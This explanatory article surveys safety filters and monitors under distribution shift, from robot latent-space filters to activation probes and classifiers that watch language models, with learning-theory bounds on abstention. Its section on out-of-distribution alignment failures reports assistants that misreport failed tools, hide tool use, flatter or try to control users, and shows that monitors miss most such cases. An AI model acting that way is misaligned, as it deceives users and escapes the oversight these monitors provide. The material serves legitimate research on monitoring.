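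A real robot arm had to toss a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers replayed recorded attempts in 480 runs, half based on successes and half on failures. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe and the new method both prevented many failures, while the other two filters prevented few. When the images were ten steps (two-thirds of a second) old, the best of the older filters prevented half as many failures as the new method. UNISafe's score stayed low in the paper's example, probably because an old image of a familiar scene still looks familiar.

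A filter that compares predictions with observations can react only after an error has occurred, and it learns only about actions that the robot has taken. The slippery zone changed the car's speed whatever the driver did, so the error appeared immediately. But if a wet road halves the braking power of the car with strong brakes, the car still moves exactly as predicted at a steady 20 m/s, and no error appears to make the filter more cautious. Unless the filter already keeps a margin, it starts to brake 25 metres from the tree, as on a dry road, and detects an error only when it is too late to stop. Until the car brakes, the data from this road contain no braking, which is another failure of positivity.

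### Safe and unsafe states with the same representation

A prediction error can't reveal what the encoder leaves out. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, by Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), describes a robot arm that holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and must lift it before the wax overheats. A filter trained with both an infrared camera and an ordinary camera lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials. A filter with only the ordinary camera failed in 17 of 20, because the images show too little about the temperature.

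*Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) proves that in some systems no monitor can make up for information the encoder discards. Its example has two variables, and the encoder keeps only the first. The second grows exponentially from any positive starting value, making the system less and less safe. If it starts at zero, it stays there and the system remains safe. The encoder produces the same representation in both cases, and the model predicts it perfectly. Ensemble disagreement and prediction error depend only on the representation and the actions, so neither can distinguish the two cases. If the discarded variable instead shrinks on its own, a fixed extra safety margin can be enough.

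The same loss of information can also make a filter too cautious. If a safe state and an unsafe state have the same representation, the filter can't tell them apart, and a filter calibrated to miss few hazards will refuse both. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian measured this in a simulated maze, where a ball must reach a goal without touching the walls or a block. The block's position changes between episodes and is visible only in the camera images.

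The paper groups 96,000 recorded transitions into cells with similar representations and actions. Suppose one cell contains 90 safe transitions and 10 hazards. A filter that makes one decision per cell can avoid the hazards only by refusing the safe transitions too. To reject every recorded hazard, the filter must therefore refuse at least the share of all safe transitions that lie in such mixed cells. The paper calls this share the overlap. Unlike the overlap between treatment groups, it should be as low as possible.

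The study compared three encoders: one from a world model trained without safety labels, one from a world model trained with them, and a separate network trained only to predict safety. For each encoder, the researchers trained an ordinary classifier that could also make distinctions within cells, and calibrated it to accept about 2 per cent of hazards.

| Encoder | Safe transitions in mixed cells | Safe actions refused | Hazards caused by the block accepted | Goals reached |
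|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model without safety labels | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model with safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The first encoder kept almost no information about the block. The researchers created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same action safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter on this encoder classified both scenes the same way in every pair, while the filter on the separate encoder classified both correctly in 86 per cent of pairs. Training the world model with safety labels, as UNISafe does, raised the share of pairs classified correctly only from 0 to 10 per cent.

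The fourth column also shows that an overall guarantee can hide a much higher error rate for one kind of hazard. All three filters met the 2 per cent limit for hazards overall, most of which involved walls. A filter that could barely detect the block accepted 15 per cent of the hazards the block caused, but it still met the limit because it caught nearly all the others.

Without a filter, the ball reached 72 per cent of the reachable goals, but 48 per cent of all episodes ended in a collision. With the separate encoder, the ball reached as many goals and collisions fell to about 7 per cent. The other two filters allowed even fewer collisions, largely because they stopped the ball before it had moved far.

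The share of mixed cells depends on how finely the researchers divide the data. Doubling the number of groups of similar representations lowered it to about 85 per cent for the first encoder and 37 per cent for the third, but didn't change their ranking. The results come from one maze and one world model, and the hazards in the calibration data came from random actions, not from the planner that the filters later supervised. The separate encoder also needed labelled hazards, which a careful demonstrator doesn't supply. Hazards made up about 17 per cent of the recorded transitions.

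## Text monitors and classifiers that may abstain

The robot filters relied on encoders trained on little beyond one robot's recordings. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are trained on an enormous range of writing. They learn to turn text into long lists of numbers called activations, which they use to produce an answer. A monitor that reads these activations may therefore recognise something in a text even when the text is unlike the monitor's own training data.

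McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, built such a monitor to detect high-stakes conversations, in which a poor answer could do serious harm. Their probe is a small classifier that takes as input the activations from one layer of the monitored model (layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B). The model computes these activations anyway, so the probe uses about a millionth of the compute needed to run a separate language model.

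This monitor learns from labelled examples of both high-stakes and low-stakes texts, whereas a constraint learner sees only demonstrations of permitted behaviour. The monitor's task is therefore easier, and a lack of examples from one class can't explain its errors on new data.

GPT-4o wrote the training data, about 8,000 short texts in four languages. The test data came from six outside collections: chatbot conversations, records of AI systems using software tools, medical reports, dialogues between doctors and patients, social media posts about mental health, and requests meant to provoke harmful replies. GPT-4o labelled these too, and people who checked a sample agreed with 87 per cent of its labels. The researchers dropped every text that GPT-4o rated between 4 and 7 on a ten-point scale of stakes, so the tests leave out borderline cases that a deployed monitor would have to judge.

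On new texts from GPT-4o, the probe's AUROC (its chance of ranking a random high-stakes text above a random low-stakes one) was above 0.99. On the six outside collections, the average fell to about 0.92. At a threshold that produces false alarms on 1 per cent of low-stakes texts, the best probe detected only 43 per cent of the high-stakes ones, while the best language model in the comparison detected 55 per cent. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that the probe shouldn't be used alone where false alarms affect users directly. They suggest setting its false-alarm rate at perhaps 20 to 40 per cent and using it as a first filter that passes suspicious cases to a more compute-intensive monitor.

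### Familiar meanings in unfamiliar words

A good argument for trusting a probe beyond its training data is that it works with activations, which can be similar even when the texts are not. Long texts rarely repeat, so almost every new conversation differs from the recorded text. A surgeon's report on a risky heart operation and a message about a gas leak share few words, but the model may represent both as situations in which somebody could get hurt. The training data would then cover new conversations much better in the representation than in the text, and the probe may have seen similar activations in training where a classifier based on word counts would have to extrapolate.

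The tests support this argument. A classifier that used only words classified 88.9 per cent of the training texts correctly, but the best word-based classifier did far worse than the probe on the outside collections. Probes trained on texts in one language also worked about as well in the others. The provocative requests were closer to the training data in word frequency than the chatbot conversations were, but the probe did better on the conversations (AUROC 0.95 against 0.90).

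*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026), a newer study of similar design, further supports the argument but also shows its limits. Checkervarty trained probes on a different model, Gemma-3-27B, and reused four of the six outside collections. Four language models wrote the training texts. When their instructions described the kinds of conversation in the test sets, 80 examples were enough for an average AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93, and 590 raised it only to between 0.93 and 0.95. When the instructions described only the concept, 590 examples gave 0.84 to 0.90. Even these probes benefited somewhat from the test sources, because a small labelled sample from them determined when training stopped.

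Checkervarty also trained probes on one kind of conversation and tested them on the other kinds, for three concepts. The table gives the median AUROC.

| What the probe looks for | Other kinds, generated texts | Other kinds, real texts |
|---|---|---|
| A high-stakes situation | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| A reply that could harm a person | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| A reply that follows the user's instruction | 0.80 | 0.59 |

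A probe trained to detect high stakes in one setting can largely detect them in another. Probes for instruction-following do not do much better than guessing on real texts. A probe trained on needless refusals was close to chance on every other way of ignoring an instruction, such as answering an earlier question again. The model, layer and type of probe were the same for all three concepts, so whether a probe works on a new text depends on the concept it is meant to detect.

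It would help if engineers could predict in advance, from the activations, how much training data each test set will need. Checkervarty tried 118 measurements, most of them based on activations, and none met the study's criteria for a reliable predictor. The kinds of conversation were about equally distinct in the activations for all three concepts, but the probes transferred well for one concept and badly for another.

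### Failures outside the chosen test sets

Good results on chosen test sets don't limit the error on others. Even if a probe did well on six collections drawn at random from all those it might be used on, we could say with 95 per cent confidence only that it would fail on fewer than 39 per cent of such collections. The six collections in the first study weren't drawn at random, and the probe did poorly on one of them, the mental health posts. Almost every competing language model did better there, and the researchers don't know why.

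*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, by Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), tests monitors on types of failure missing from their training data. The researchers trained a language model as a safety classifier on 85,164 labelled conversations that excluded seven types of failure. They set the threshold so that 1 per cent of familiar safe conversations caused a false alarm. The classifier then detected 90.8 per cent of familiar unsafe conversations, but on average only 31.3 per cent across the seven unfamiliar types. The last column of the table shows the results when a detector of unfamiliar activations is added.

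| Type of conversation | Classifier alone | With unfamiliarity detector |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.3% |
| Assistant tries to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Assistant hides its use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Assistant misreports a failed or missing tool | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Assistant writes insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |

In the training data, calls to software tools always succeeded, and the conversations containing them were labelled safe. When a call failed in the test and the assistant pretended that it had worked, the classifier still rated the conversation as safe. The underlying language model's original training text probably included many software failures, but the classifier's training data had no examples of how to judge them. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model's internal representation can merge cases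 whose differences didn't matter in training. If so, the similarity between representations that helps a probe recognise high-stakes situations described in new words can also lead it to classify a new failure as if it were a success from the training data.

The detector in the table measures Mahalanobis distance, which is how far a conversation's activations lie from the average safe training conversation, relative to the spread of the training data in each direction. It raised the average detection rate on the seven unfamiliar types from 31.3 to 38.1 per cent. But it made the monitor flag 98.4 per cent of harmless conversations translated into Swahili, none of which the classifier alone had flagged. Like the robots' conformal thresholds, the 1 per cent limit applied only to familiar data. An ensemble of five classifiers did no better than one, because their scores were highly correlated.

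Once the Swahili problem was noticed, adding twenty harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's training data cut false alarms to 7.6 per cent and left the detection rate unchanged. Adding 32 labelled examples from the outside collections also noticeably improved the probe of McKenzie and colleagues. These were practical gaps that a little data could fill, but adding variety in general is less dependable. When Feng and colleagues trained classifiers on six of the seven missing types and tested them on the seventh, the variety clearly helped with some failures but made little difference for most.

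### Errors and abstentions with a guarantee

Any proof about unfamiliar inputs needs assumptions, but they can be weaker than one might expect. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) allows deployment inputs to come from any source, but it assumes that the classifier may abstain and has an unlabeled sample of those inputs.

The main result makes these assumptions:

- The labelled examples are independent draws from one source, and the unlabelled inputs are independent draws from the deployment source.
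- The same rule determines the correct labels in both.
- That rule belongs to a known class with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that rules in the class can label in every possible way. For linear rules, it is about the number of features.

The algorithm, Rejectron, first finds a rule h in the class that fits all the labelled examples. It then searches the class for another rule that agrees with h on every labelled example but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the deployment inputs. If it finds one, the classifier will abstain wherever the two disagree. The algorithm repeats the search on the remaining inputs until it finds no such rule, which takes at most 1/ε rounds.

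The proof treats the correct rule as a possible rival to h. The two agree on every labelled example because h fits them all. If h were still wrong on more than a share ε of the deployment sample, the search could have picked the correct rule and would not have stopped. The classifier also never abstains on a labelled example, so it will rarely abstain on new inputs from the same source.

With n labelled examples, n unlabelled inputs, VC dimension d and a failure probability of δ, let

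ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier gives a wrong verdict on at most 2ε* of future deployment inputs and abstains on at most ε* of familiar ones. For n = 100,000, d = 10 and δ = 0.05, this is

ε* = √(80 × 12.2 / 100,000) + 8 × 5.77 / 100,000 ≈ 0.099.

The classifier is therefore wrong on at most about 20 per cent of deployment inputs and abstains on at most about 10 per cent of familiar ones. With a million inputs of each kind, these limits fall to 6.8 and 3.4 per cent. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better for some classes, so halving the limits takes roughly four times as much data.

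A linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B takes 8,192 activations as input, so under this bound, getting ε* down to 0.05 would require about 550 million labelled texts and as many unlabelled ones. The bound describes the worst case, and a real probe may do much better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will. The bound also applies only to the average over all deployment inputs, so if 1 per cent of conversations are high-stakes, a classifier could miss every one of them and still have an error rate of only 1 per cent.

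The theorem doesn't directly limit abstentions in deployment either. Suppose 70 per cent of deployment inputs come from the familiar source and the rest are new. With the 100,000 examples above, the classifier may abstain on up to 40 per cent of deployment inputs, which is the 10 per cent limit for familiar data plus the 30 per cent that are new. If training and deployment have no inputs in common, it may abstain on everything. A finer limit uses the concentrability ratio from offline reinforcement learning. Abstentions on inputs that are at most three times as common in deployment as in training make up at most 3 × 10 = 30 per cent of all deployment inputs.

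The approach can work even if every label is "permitted", as in a log of demonstrations. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this with an interval on a line, like a road where parking is forbidden on one unbroken stretch. The log lists the places where the bread driver parked legally. The forbidden stretch must lie in a gap between two of these places, or beyond the last one at either end, but the log doesn't show which. Suppose other drivers ask about 1,000 parking places. The monitor abstains in every gap with more than ten requests and permits the rest. Since the forbidden stretch lies in only one gap, the monitor wrongly permits at most ten requests. If there could be five forbidden stretches, it could wrongly permit up to 50, and if any set of places could be forbidden, the argument would give no limit.

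The assumption that the labelling rule stays the same can fail. McKenzie and colleagues mention an AI system that supplies live trading information for a financial company, where looking up a share price is high-stakes, though it is routine elsewhere. If the text doesn't mention the company, the same words need different labels in the two settings, and no classifier that reads only the text can get both right. Even small departures matter, because if the best rule in the class is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs in both training and deployment, the unavoidable rate of errors and abstentions can be of the order of 10 per cent, the square root of 0.01.

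### When unfamiliar inputs can't be recognised

A monitor trained without any deployment inputs has a harder task, because it must label familiar inputs correctly and detect unfamiliar ones after learning only from familiar examples. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study when this task is learnable. By their definition, a task is learnable if an algorithm with enough data can perform as close as we like to the best classifier in its class. They require the same sample size to work for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar sources under consideration.

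If any combination of familiar and unfamiliar sources is possible, no algorithm can do well on all of them when the class of classifiers contains more than one way of dividing inputs into familiar and unfamiliar. For example, if both sources produce the same single input, the best classifier labels it familiar when 1 per cent of deployment inputs come from the unfamiliar source, but unfamiliar when 90 per cent do. The training data are identical in the two cases, so any algorithm does badly in at least one of them. A representation can create this problem by itself if it merges inputs that differ in the raw data, as the maze robot's encoder did with safe and unsafe scenes.

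Fang and colleagues prove that the problem often remains even when the two sources never produce the same input. A class of classifiers with a finite VC dimension can't include every possible boundary, so for some pairs of sources every classifier in the class makes mistakes on one or the other. Which mistakes are preferable again depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, and the training data contain no information about that. For ordinary fully connected neural networks, detection is learnable in this setting only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Texts of limited length meet that condition, but with a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10^400 texts of a hundred words, so the exception is of little practical use.

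Fang and colleagues also find conditions under which detection is learnable, for example when the familiar and unfamiliar images clearly differ in both content and style. They conclude that we shouldn't expect one detector to work everywhere. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several of the negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability, a weaker standard in which the amount of data needed may depend on the case. But an engineer who doesn't know which case applies may not know how much data is enough.

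The impossibility results don't apply to Rejectron because it has a different task. It doesn't have to identify unfamiliar inputs, and it may classify one if every remaining rival classifier gives nearly the same labels. It also has information about where the deployment inputs are concentrated, which Fang and colleagues' learner never gets.

### Accepting or refusing a whole sample

Rejectron decides input by input whether to abstain, and each round requires finding the best-fitting rule in the class, which can take far too long to compute. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, give an algorithm that makes a simpler decision. It examines a sample of unlabelled deployment inputs and either refuses the whole sample or accepts it and supplies a classifier. It must meet two conditions, each with high probability: if it accepts, the classifier's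 error in deployment is at most ε, and if the deployment inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, it accepts. When the two distributions differ, it may refuse even if the classifier would have worked well.

One version of the test compares moments, which are averages of the features and of their products. If any moment up to a chosen degree differs too much between the deployment sample and the training distribution, the algorithm refuses to classify. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the labelled data and classifies by its sign. The squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If enough moments match, two polynomials that nearly agree in training must also nearly agree in deployment. Comparing moments is much easier than checking that the distributions match in every respect, but the number of moments still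 grows quickly. The text probe's 8,192 activations have about 34 million moments up to degree two.

A second version shows that a proof can cover inputs far outside the training data. Suppose a straight line through the origin separates permitted from forbidden points on a plane, and the labelled data determine its angle to within one degree either way. Only points in two narrow wedges around the line are in doubt. If 2 per cent of the deployment sample falls in the wedges, the error on that sample is at most 2 per cent, even if every point in it is ten times as far from the origin as any training point. This extrapolation relies on the assumption that the boundary is straight. If the boundary curves beyond the training data, the test can pass while the classifier is wrong.

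Klivans and colleagues assume nothing about the deployment inputs, but their efficient algorithms require training inputs with a known, regular distribution, such as a bell curve in every direction. Nobody has shown that a language model's activations meet this requirement. They also prove that the running time must grow exponentially with the number of features when the rules to be learned are convex regions, which are a natural way to describe many physical obstacles.

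The guarantee weakens when no rule in the class fits both training and deployment perfectly. Let λ be the smallest sum of training error and deployment error that any one rule in the class can achieve. The accepted classifier's error may be as large as a constant times λ, plus ε, and no algorithm can avoid this dependence on λ. A test on unlabelled inputs cannot reveal how large λ is. At the financial company, λ would be high if price questions were common, but a sample of its conversations could still pass the test by matching the training texts in every statistical moment.
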